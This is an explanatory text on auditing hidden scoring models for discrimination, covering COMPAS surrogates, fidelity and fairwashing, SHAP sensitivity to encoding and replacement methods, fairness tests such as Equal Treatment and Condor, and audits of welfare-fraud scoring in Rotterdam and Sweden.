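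Calling COMPAS a model with 137 inputs exaggerates how much is missing. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker's *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26.

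Even one missing input can reverse an audit's conclusion. When the example lender withheld N in the first section, the best-fitting formula was 1.6A + I. The false weight arises because N averages 0.8 in group +1 and −0.8 in group −1 among applicants with the same income, and the regression attributes the effect of that difference to A:

Apparent weight on A = true weight on A + (weight on N × change in N per unit of A) = 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

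The change in N is measured among people with the same income. A larger sample would not correct the error. With 6,000 applicants, the 95 percent interval for the weight would run from about 1.57 to 1.63, and the auditor would be confident in a false estimate. The error can also hide discrimination. The second lender's formula, 2N + I − 1.9A, would appear to give A a weight of −1.9 + 1.6 = −0.3.

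Tan and colleagues' test would detect the missing N only if N predicts repayment, because the two models' errors are correlated only in that case. The test would therefore miss the case most like redlining, in which N has nothing to do with repayment and the lender penalises people for where they live without any gain in accuracy.

Comparing the surrogate with an outcome model gives some protection. If N mattered as much for repayment as it does for the score, the outcome model would also give A a weight of 1.6, and the difference between the curves would be zero. If N were irrelevant to repayment, the outcome model would give A no weight, and the difference of 1.6 would correctly show that the scores disadvantage one group more than its repayment justifies. Rudin and colleagues reject the COMPAS results from this method because so many inputs are missing. Their objection defeats any claim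 that COMPAS itself uses race, but the finding that its scores differ by race more than reoffending does, among people with similar recorded histories, can still hold.

If the auditor uses FairML to project A out of the surrogate 1.6A + I and set A to zero, scores move by 1.9 points and the influence is 3.61, the same as for the lender's real formula. Without N, the auditor reaches the wrong explanation, but the surrogate still preserves the total connection between group and score.

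For COMPAS, then, 0.23 might be a reasonable estimate of how much information about race reaches the labels, directly or through other variables. But ProPublica had claimed that a racial difference remained after adjusting for age and prior offences. Projection undoes this adjustment by removing traces of race from both variables. A model that ignored race but relied heavily on prior offences could therefore also get a high influence score for race, so FairML's result does not strengthen ProPublica's claim.

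Adebayo acknowledged that firm conclusions would require access to COMPAS. He reported that more complicated surrogates gave consistent results, but those surrogates were built from the same data and so were missing the same inputs. He gave no figure for how closely any of them matched the real scores.

### Error rates and calibration

ProPublica reached its best-known finding without a surrogate, by comparing COMPAS's labels with what 7,214 defendants did in the two years after they were scored. It counted medium and high scores together as higher risk.

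| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Labelled higher risk, and reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The first two percentages in each column are error rates among people with the same outcome. ProPublica saw the differences in these rates between columns as evidence of bias. Northpointe disagreed and defended COMPAS on the basis of predictive parity, a form of calibration that requires people with the same label to reoffend at similar rates regardless of race. The figures of 63 and 59 percent come close to meeting this requirement. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

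Both sides' figures can be right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If COMPAS had identified 72 percent of reoffenders in each group, and 63 percent of those it labelled higher risk in each group had reoffended, it would still have wrongly labelled as higher risk 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27 percent of white defendants who did not. A better formula could reduce these errors, but an imperfect score cannot equalise all three measures while reoffending rates differ.

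In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) examined the dates on which defendants were screened and found an important error in how ProPublica had built its two-year datasets. The error affects audits that compare COMPAS with the outcomes in those datasets.

### Age and race in later reanalyses

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula despite the missing inputs. The company's guide described the score as a weighted sum that included age. The researchers looked for people with no earlier arrests and no known history that would raise their score. If every other term in the formula was at its minimum for these people, any differences in their scores had to come from age.

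The unrounded score fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 per year up to 50, and by 0.021 after that, whereas a weighted sum would have produced a straight line. Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners and was not meant to cover how the company transformed variables. Rudin and colleagues took this reply as a sign that they had been right about age.

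They argued that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression actually used three age bands, but these create a similar problem. The researchers estimated that a 26-year-old scores about 0.74 points higher than a 44-year-old because of age, yet ProPublica put both in the same band. Black defendants were also younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. The regression could therefore have attributed to race some of the effect of age within each band.

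Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error of a weighted sum from 0.572 to 0.562, and the improvement was similarly small for three models that were more flexible. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once they accounted for age and criminal history.

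Even a weak association with race may matter to a defendant. If the people were split evenly between two racial groups, the improvement from 0.572 to 0.562 would correspond to a gap of about 0.2 points between otherwise similar people. Among defendants under 33, being three or four years younger has about the same effect. Accuracy barely improves because scores vary so much for other reasons. The calculation does not show that COMPAS uses race, since the gap could come from missing inputs such as employment.

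Age also helps explain the error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicted rearrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones, and missed white reoffenders about 10 points more often than Black ones. These gaps are roughly half the size of those ProPublica found for COMPAS. People may still disagree about whether a rule that uses only age is fair.

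The researchers also found defendants with long criminal records but very low scores, including one with 40 prior charges and the lowest possible score for violence. They suspected that someone had entered the data incorrectly or left it out. A surrogate trained on the public records would be fitted to such mistakes as if they were part of the formula.

### Many surrogates that fit equally well

A surrogate that uses race may fit the scores no better than one that does not. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) raises this objection to ProPublica's regression and proposes examining all the models that fit well instead of interpreting one.

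Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, applied this idea to COMPAS. They measured a model's reliance on an input by scrambling that input and dividing the new error by the original error, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Among all the well-fitting surrogates they considered, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. The data were therefore compatible with a COMPAS that did not rely on either and with one whose error would rise by 56 percent if both were scrambled. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single weight, but the range covers only surrogates built from the available inputs.

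### How much fidelity guarantees

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the hidden model. Auditors usually report it as an average over everyone, but to audit for discrimination they also need to know how the errors differ between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the error in a surrogate's estimate of the disparity between two groups equals the difference between its average errors in those groups. These errors are signed, so scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low within a group.

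We may learn little from a surrogate's average fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the lender's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The best-fitting weighted sums for the example lender illustrate this.

| Inputs available | Surrogate | Fidelity | Weight on A | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, N and I | 2N + I | 100% | 0 | 3.8 |
| A and N | 2N + 0.3A | 85% | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| N | 2.24N | 84% | none | 3.58 |
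| A and I | 1.6A + I | 76% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| I | 1.48I | 37% | none | 0.89 |

The surrogate 1.6A + I has lower fidelity than 2.24N but reproduces the disparity exactly. The errors of any least-squares fit that includes A average zero in both groups, so the theorem guarantees that the fit has the right disparity. However, this surrogate badly misrepresents how the lender treats A.

The quality of the imitation often differs between groups in real data. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four popular methods on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7 percent, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below the average. Training the surrogates to perform well for every group reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

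*Fairwashing* (2019) describes how a company could exploit this freedom by publishing a surrogate that matches most of its model's decisions but looks much fairer. If a surrogate agreed with 90 percent of the example lender's decisions and differed only by approving group −1 applicants whom the lender rejected, it would approve an extra 20 percent of that group. An auditor who accepted the surrogate because of its 90 percent fidelity would measure the gap in approval rates as 58 percentage points instead of 78.

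A hidden model is much easier to imitate when the auditor can query it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 hidden medical models and built surrogates for them, taking a median of 16 minutes per audit. On average, the surrogates differed from the originals by 0.126 in log-odds, enough to change a 50 percent risk to about 53 percent. They were least accurate for neural networks.

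A surrogate can closely match a model's individual scores before it accurately estimates a disparity between groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained surrogates to imitate language classifiers, including one for abusive speech. The surrogates' scores closely matched the classifiers' after a few hundred queries, but their estimates of the difference in AUC between groups became accurate only after about 500 to 750. An auditor should therefore check the disparity itself before deciding that a surrogate has been trained on enough examples.

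Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence changed. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their original predictions but only 0.45 between the effects of deleting sentences. Part of the agreement on predictions arose because both models answered correctly.

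Even perfect fidelity on a table of real people can leave direct influence unknown. Suppose every applicant in group +1 had N = 1 and every applicant in group −1 had N = −1. The formulas 2N + I and 2A + I would then agree on every applicant's score, although only the second uses A. An auditor who could query the lender's model could tell them apart with one invented applicant who has A = +1, N = −1 and average income. The first formula would return −2 and the second +2.

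## Shapley explanations: how encoding and correlation change the verdict

Auditors who can query a model often use SHAP, a software tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. For each prediction, SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the difference between that person's score and the model's average output among the inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, call it the most widely adopted tool of its kind. Auditors often treat a high value for age or race as a sign that the model may be discriminating.

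The example lender's average score is zero, and the applicant with N = 0.5 and I = −0.2 scores 0.8. For a weighted sum, SHAP's usual calculation multiplies each input's weight by the input's difference from its average. N therefore gets 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, income gets −0.2 and A gets 0. These values add up to 0.8.

### Regrouping age and race

Hwang and colleagues tested whether the way an analyst records an input changes its apparent importance. They used 2018 US census survey data from Virginia. One model predicted whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance.

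In one case, replacing a person's exact age with the median age of one of 12 equally wide bands, while keeping the income model fixed, reduced the size of age's SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth. For a 22-year-old in the insurance data, banding made age's SHAP value negligible because it replaced an unusual exact age with a broad, common band of younger adults.

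Suppose an analyst splits the example lender's N into two bands, above and below zero, and replaces each value with the median of its band, about 0.8 or −0.8. The SHAP value for the neighbourhood score then falls from 4 to 1.6 for an applicant with N = 2 and rises from 1.0 to 1.6 for an applicant with N = 0.5. Banding shrinks the SHAP values of applicants far from the average and can raise those of applicants near it.

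It also changes the model's input, so the explanation may no longer match the real decision. Hwang and colleagues searched for band boundaries that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible, as a lender hiding age discrimination might. The SHAP values still added up to the original decision for 89 percent of people in the income data with two bands, and for 95 percent with seven.

An auditor could look for mismatched decisions, but this check is weak because banding can change a score without changing the decision. If the applicant with N = 2 has an income of −0.2, banding lowers the score from 3.8 to 1.4, but the lender approves the applicant either way. Comparing the scores would expose the change.

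Regrouping race had an even stronger effect. Merging white and Black people into one category in the insurance data reduced the importance of race almost to zero, while 98 percent of explanations still matched the decisions. Merging two groups hides any difference in how a model treats them.

The study's largest figure, a shift of 20 places in the ranking of age, needs careful interpretation. The researchers retrained the model on banded ages in that experiment, so the new model may really have relied less on age. The income data also have only eight inputs, so a shift of 20 places is possible only because the software gives each category, such as each occupation, its own column.

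Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. In practice, an auditor should obtain the raw records and the code that converts them into model inputs, and run SHAP on inputs in the form the deployed model receives. If race occupies several columns, the auditor should add up their SHAP values before ranking it.

### Two ways to replace a missing input

Shapley values depend on adding inputs one at a time, so SHAP must estimate the model's output when only some inputs are known. It does this by averaging the output over possible values of the rest. Independent replacement draws those values from the whole dataset, as Quantitative Input Influence does, while conditional replacement draws them only from people who share the known values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods give the same results only when the inputs are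 independent.

Suppose the auditor knows only that an applicant to the example lender belongs to group +1. Members of that group average 0.8 on N and 0.3 on income, so knowing A raises the expected score from 0 to 1.9 under conditional replacement. Independent replacement draws N and income from both groups, so the expected score stays at 0.

The table shows the full Shapley values for the applicant who scores 0.8, assuming normal noise. The last column excludes A from the inputs to explain.

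| Input | Independent | Conditional | Conditional, A not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.93 | |
| N | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| I | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.37 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Conditional replacement makes A the most important input, although the lender's formula gives it no weight. It also makes N's Shapley value depend on whether the auditor lists A, even though the model is the same.

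### The case for independent replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. Although group may affect where a person lives, an auditor can change any one of the model's inputs without changing the others, and independent replacement corresponds to that experiment.

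One example has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional replacement attributes 0.25 to each input, because knowing either one reveals the output. Independent replacement attributes the full 0.5 to the first input and nothing to the second.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but used independent replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered the approximation the right method and warned other researchers against "improving" it.

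The main objection to independent replacement is that it tests the model on combinations of features that rarely or never occur in real people. In the example lender's data, fewer than 1 in 200 members of group −1 have a neighbourhood score as high as the average in group +1, but independent replacement routinely creates such people. This is harmless when the model is a weighted sum, because it applies the same weights to every case. A more flexible model may give arbitrary outputs for such people, because it has had little or no training on similar cases.

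Drawing each missing value separately, instead of taking them all from one person, also creates more impossible combinations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found explanations based on separate draws the clearest. This is a reason for caution, because those explanations rely on the least realistic data.

### The case for conditional replacement

Conditional replacement keeps the data realistic, and it can reveal that a model depends on information it never receives directly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of 25,535 Americans. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional replacement because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest that the same calculation could expose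 a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded.

They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and tested this in two settings. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from Lending Club. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent replacement. But the test favoured that method because the model was a logistic regression, and for such models independent replacement measures exactly how much the risk score (on the log-odds scale) changes when an input moves to its average.

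In the second setting, the researchers wanted to learn about the world. They used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. Conditional replacement identified more of the 40 genes, because the model had used some genes and ignored others that carried similar information. A different training method that spread weight over correlated genes had a similar benefit without conditional replacement.

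An auditor can use independent replacement to check whether the lender's formula uses A, and conditional replacement to measure how the expected score changes once someone learns an applicant's group. An auditor who confuses the two could wrongly accuse the lender of using race directly, or wrongly clear it of any connection with race.

When the second question is about groups, the average scores of +1.9 and −1.9 answer it more simply than a Shapley value, because they already show what we learn from knowing A. The Shapley value of 0.93 is harder to interpret because it depends on which other inputs are listed and on how SHAP divides credit among them.

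Both versions can also miss a protected attribute entirely. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example with an input that is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a protected attribute equal to its square. The model uses only the input, so independent replacement gives the attribute zero. Conditional replacement also gives it zero, because the input averages zero whether its square is 1 or 4. Yet if the model approved everyone above 1.5, it would approve half of one group and nobody in the other.

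*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses a causal diagram to split an input's effect into direct and indirect parts. If group affects N and income, and nothing else links them, A gets 0.95 for the same applicant, all of it indirect. This is closer to what an auditor of redlining wants to know, but an outside auditor rarely has a diagram that both sides accept.

### Rankings that change after retraining

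Correlation can also change SHAP's ranking of the inputs when a lender retrains its model. Suppose the example lender holds two nearly identical neighbourhood scores. One training run may put most of the weight on the first score and the next may put it on the second. SHAP then ranks the inputs differently, even though the two models make almost the same predictions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Conditional replacement does not solve the problem if the correlated inputs affect the outcome equally. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1 percent, but left interchangeable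 inputs tied.

They conclude that using SHAP to look for proxies in a single model is "provably unreliable". That conclusion is too broad for an audit of a model already in use. SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, as they acknowledge, and an applicant rejected by the current model has no interest in how another version would have ranked the inputs. The theorem matters when an auditor draws conclusions about the lender's methods in general, or about its next model. Outside auditors usually cannot retrain the model 25 times to check.

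### Benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution for real data, so Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created three artificial tasks with known formulas. Each had 5,000 records and 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. Katakam compared five methods, including Katakam's own method and LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one person.

The table shows how well each method ranked the inputs, where 1 is perfect, and what share of credit it gave to irrelevant ones.

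| Task | SHAP: ranking | SHAP: irrelevant credit | LIME: ranking | LIME: irrelevant credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.64 | 16% | 0.70 | 17% |
| Curved relationships | 0.51 | 41% | 0.36 | 62% |
| Interacting inputs | 0.47 | 50% | 0.23 | 63% |

Katakam's method ranked the inputs most accurately in all three tasks, though it barely beat SHAP for curved relationships. When inputs interacted, it still assigned 40 percent of the credit to irrelevant inputs.

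These figures probably overstate the methods' errors, because Katakam compared the attributions with the formula that generated the data, but the methods were explaining a neural network trained on those data. The network fitted its training records perfectly, including their random noise, so it may have used some irrelevant inputs. Even so, an auditor should not treat a small SHAP value for race as proof that a complicated model uses it.

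Katakam also compared the five methods on the Adult census data and on credit card default records. For each method, Katakam removed the inputs it ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. The methods were nearly tied, which gives an auditor little reason to prefer one of them for ranking inputs across a whole dataset.

### Splitting a disparity among inputs

Shapley values for individual people can also be combined to explain a gap between groups. For each input, the auditor averages the values in each group and subtracts one average from the other. With independent replacement, the example lender's disparity splits as before, into 3.2 for N, 0.6 for income and 0 for A. Conditional replacement gives about 1.7 to N, 0.3 to income and 1.8 to A. Both splits add up to the full disparity, so an auditor cannot use the total to choose between them.

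Amri-Jouidel and colleagues first divide an outcome measure, such as the approval rate, between the groups, and then divide each group's share among the inputs. An input's contribution to the gap is the difference between its contributions to the two groups' shares. They also derived a statistical test for whether this difference is larger than chance would produce. In their analysis of the Adult data, they found that marital status narrowed a gap between men and women.

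Keeping the two groups' figures separate helps in deciding what to change, because features that affect the groups differently can contribute equally to the gap. Suppose income raises approval rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its role would narrow the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status instead raises men's approval rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would raise women's rate.

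To make the results less dependent on the peculiarities of the Shapley value, the researchers repeated the calculation with four related formulas and took a majority vote of the five results. The vote cannot correct errors in the model or data, because those affect all five.

### Comparing explanations between groups

A model can produce equal results for two groups while using their inputs very differently. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, Ferrara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for this called Equal Treatment. The auditor computes each person's Shapley values, leaves out the one for the protected attribute, and trains a second model, the inspector, to predict the person's group from the rest. The audited model fails the test if the inspector's AUC on new people is clearly above 0.5. The method needs no record of what later happened to the people, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence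 of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) emphasises.

If the Shapley values reveal nothing about group, neither do the scores, because each score is the average score plus the sum of the person's Shapley values. But the Shapley values can reveal group even when the scores don't. The second lender's formula, 2N + I − 1.9A, gives both groups the same distribution of scores, so guessing group from the score has an AUC of 0.5. The Shapley values for N and income still differ sharply between the groups, and an inspector could use them to guess group with an AUC of about 0.97.

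The inspector also improves on tests of the input data alone. In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues gave a model an input correlated with group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. Tests of the data gave a false positive, while the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5. On census income data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better from Shapley values than from predictions, and education contributed most to the difference.

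Mougan and colleagues also compared independent and conditional replacement on four census tasks and found almost identical AUCs. But they used only linear models, for which both kinds of Shapley value are weighted sums of the same inputs, so a linear inspector can usually extract the same information from either. The result is weak evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't matter for more flexible models.

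The name "Equal Treatment" can mislead, because a model can fail the test while applying the same formula to everyone, which many people would call equal treatment. A lender that scored everyone on income alone would fail, with an AUC of about 0.67, because the groups have different incomes. A failed test is a reason to examine the inputs that caused it.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, propose comparing explanations only among people with the same task-relevant characteristics. The lender that uses only income would pass this test if income counts as relevant. The example lender would still fail, because applicants with equal incomes have different neighbourhood scores. They also argue that explanations produced after training can never prove that a model is fair, because observed data cannot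 establish what caused a difference without further assumptions.

### Direct and mediated influence: the Condor test

The Condor test, which Ferrara developed with three colleagues, checks for a connection between a protected attribute and a ranking without using Shapley values. It needs only a fixed table of the ranking, the protected attribute and the inputs the auditor considers relevant to the task.

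1. Remove from both the ranking and the protected attribute whatever the relevant inputs can predict, including through curved relationships.
2. Measure the association between what remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Generate 1,000 artificial versions of the protected attribute that depend only on the relevant inputs. Count how often they produce an association at least as strong.

If this rarely happens, the ranking is linked to the attribute in a way the relevant inputs do not explain. The auditor then runs an ordinary test for any link at all and combines the two results.

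| | No link after accounting for relevant inputs | Link remains |
|---|---|---|
| No overall link | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| Overall link | Mediated influence | Direct influence |

The example lender is a case of mediated influence, because group is linked to the scores but adds nothing once N and income are known. If the lender withholds N, group is still linked to the scores after accounting for income, and the test wrongly indicates direct influence. The same happens if the auditor has N but does not accept it as relevant. In that case, "direct" means only that the influence did not pass through the inputs the auditor accepted.

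In simulations, Condor reliably detected direct influence and raised no false alarms. Ferrara and colleagues also built rankings from real COMPAS and Adult data, mixing a prediction based on relevant inputs with one based on protected attributes. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, Condor correctly found no link, while two of three established tests reported one.

In the COMPAS rankings, all the tests reported no influence when the prediction from protected attributes had less than half the weight in the mix. The researchers call this correct, but the rankings were built so that any weight above zero is direct influence. Predictions from protected attributes alone may vary too little to affect the ranking much at such weights, yet an auditor would still have passed a ranking that used protected attributes.

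In a final experiment, Condor reported that race had a direct influence in the Adult data. The "ranking" in that experiment was the recorded income category, not the output of a hidden model, so the finding concerns Americans' earnings and how incompletely the other columns explain them.

Results can also fall in the cell marked "causally impossible". The second lender's do, because its adjustment for A removes any overall link but leaves one among applicants with the same N and income. Ferrara's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that two causal paths never cancel. An auditor whose results fall in that cell should look for such an adjustment before dismissing them as an error.

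## Benefit-fraud scores in Europe: what different access revealed

Most methods for auditing a hidden model assume that the auditor can query it or has a table of people and their scores, but auditors of public benefit systems in Europe have had to work with whatever the authorities would release. These systems score benefit claimants, and officials use the scores to decide whom to investigate for fraud or mistakes. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and can delay payments that people need. *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a public employment agency (2026), notes that researchers have written a great deal about such systems but have independently evaluated few that were in use.

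Four audits came close to doing so, each with different materials.

| System | Model | Records of individuals | Outcomes of investigations | Group membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam welfare | Yes | Yes | No | Sex, age and language, but not ethnicity |
| Swedish parental benefit | No | Investigated cases only | Yes | One characteristic at a time |
| Dutch student grants | Yes, as a table of points | Yes | For a small minority | Totals only |
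| Amsterdam welfare | Yes | No | Totals only | Totals only |

### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them using a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the version used in 2020 and 2021. Its journalists had sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code, according to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

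The city eventually released the model file too, but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. Instead it sent charts of each input's distribution. The chart file also contained the real records behind the charts, without names. The city later said this disclosure "should not have happened". The journalists used the records for their tests, but the records did not show whether investigators had found fraud.

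The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, district, the length of a person's last relationship, whether the person played sports, and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language, which the journalists considered the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the data. The model combined 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, into a score between 0 and 1.

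#### Changing one trait

The journalists ran two tests on every input. In the first, they compared the scores of real people with and without a trait, which measures disparity. In the second, they changed the input for everyone in the dataset. For gender, for example, they made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman, and scored both. This paired test on thousands of people measures direct influence. They counted a score as high risk if it fell in the range of the top 10 percent of the original records.

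Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only a person's sex made a difference of almost 0.02. Other inputs must have partly offset the direct effect of sex, much as the second lender's weight on A offset its other inputs. An auditor who only compared averages would have underestimated the direct effect by about half.

Most of the disparity for parents came through other inputs. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the share of people rated high-risk rose only from 10 to about 11 percent. Parents were also more likely to have other traits that raised scores, such as having been in a relationship.

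Age had the largest effect of any single input. Changing it moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data contained little evidence for this, since only 52 people in it (0.4 percent) were under 27, compared with about 7 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients.

Setting all the inputs on Dutch proficiency to "poor" made people 2.22 times as likely to be classed as high risk as setting them all to "strong". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. The ratio measures the direct influence of language, not a gap between ethnic groups. The records did not include ethnicity, and the city refused to say how many of its welfare recipients had a migration background. Language is also an uneven proxy for origin, since Turkish speakers were under-represented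 in the high-risk group.

To decide which other inputs to change along with a trait, the journalists looked for inputs that constrained one another, and found more than 130 cases. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child, so the journalists changed both inputs together. They did not change inputs that are only correlated with parenthood. This rule is easy to defend, but it still produces some unlikely profiles, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

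#### Changing a whole profile

In decision trees, traits can affect a score differently in combination than alone, so the journalists also changed several at once. They built profiles from traits that had raised scores in the single tests and from interviews with people the city had investigated. One profile described a mother of two with money problems. Another described an Arabic-speaking man who spoke little Dutch and shared a home in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70 percent of residents are of migrant background. The journalists applied each profile to every person in the data and counted how many crossed the high-risk threshold.

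| Profile given to everyone | Share at high risk |
|---|---|
| None (original records) | 10% |
| Mother with money problems, aged 28 | Over 28% |
| Migrant man in shared housing | Over 16% |
| Migrant mother | Over 26% |

The migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be at high risk as a single Dutch man with the opposite traits. This ratio shows how far the model can separate two people, but it does not measure a disparity between groups in Rotterdam. The journalists deliberately chose traits that raised scores and compared the extremes, and they did not know how many recipients fit either profile.

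The profiles also provide little evidence that particular combinations of traits raised scores beyond the traits' separate effects. The effects of being a woman and having children, at least, were mostly additive. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without. If the combination had raised mothers' scores further, the first figure should have been larger.

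#### What the missing outcomes prevented

The journalists did not know who had broken the rules, so they could not compare error rates between groups or tell whether women or young people received higher scores because investigators had found more violations among them. Rotterdam's internal documents showed only that the model was 50 percent more accurate overall than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve, called the model "essentially random guessing".

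The training data were also unrepresentative. About half of the people in them had a recorded violation, compared with 21 percent of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. Scores in the training data were therefore higher than in the real population, which raised the journalists' threshold. When they instead used their estimate of the threshold the city would have used, the share of people given the migrant mother's profile who were classified as high risk rose from 26 percent to nearly 50 percent. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. The journalists got mostly similar results when they repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones.

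Rotterdam, which had paused the model in 2021, accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had revealed similar bias. It also agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migration background. The model's code included a script to check whether the high-risk group contained too many people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

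The Rotterdam audit established for every input whether the model used it directly, which is the first of the three claims that a complaint of discrimination can contain. The model used sex, age and language directly. The audit measured disparity only among people in the training data. Comparing the results of the tests for direct use and disparity showed roughly how much of a gap came through other inputs, but there was no gap to compare for ethnicity.

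### Sweden: the outcomes without the model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency scored parents who claimed compensation for taking time off work to care for sick children. For three years it refused requests for information about its models. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* explains that the journalists eventually got data from the agency's supervisory body, which had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not ensure equal treatment.

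The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each had found a mistake in the application. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random cases make the dataset especially useful because researchers can use them to estimate how often people in general make mistakes, which they can't do with only cases the model scored as risky.

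The journalists used the random sample to estimate the make-up of all 977,730 applicants. They then compared groups on several measures. In the table, a figure above 1 means the rate was higher for the group named first.

| Groups compared | Rate of selection | Rate of selection among people without mistakes | Share of selected people who had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
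| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The first two columns of figures show nearly the same finding. A group's rate of wrongful selection is its overall selection rate, adjusted for how often its members make mistakes and how often the model is right about them. These adjustments were small here, so a large gap in selection had to produce a large gap in wrongful selection.

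The last column shows that women differ from the other groups. The model's selections were correct more often for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish background. The agency could therefore argue that it had better grounds for investigating them, but this is only a partial defence, because they still made up a larger share of those selected than of those who had made mistakes in the random sample. The agency cannot make this argument for women, because the model selected them more often than men and its selections were correct less often. The random sample also did not show women making more mistakes.

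The random sample is small enough to leave some doubt. If about a fifth of applications contained a mistake, the margin of error on the difference in mistake rates between women and men would be about five percentage points. But even a real difference of that size would be too small to explain why the model selected women 1.5 times as often as men.

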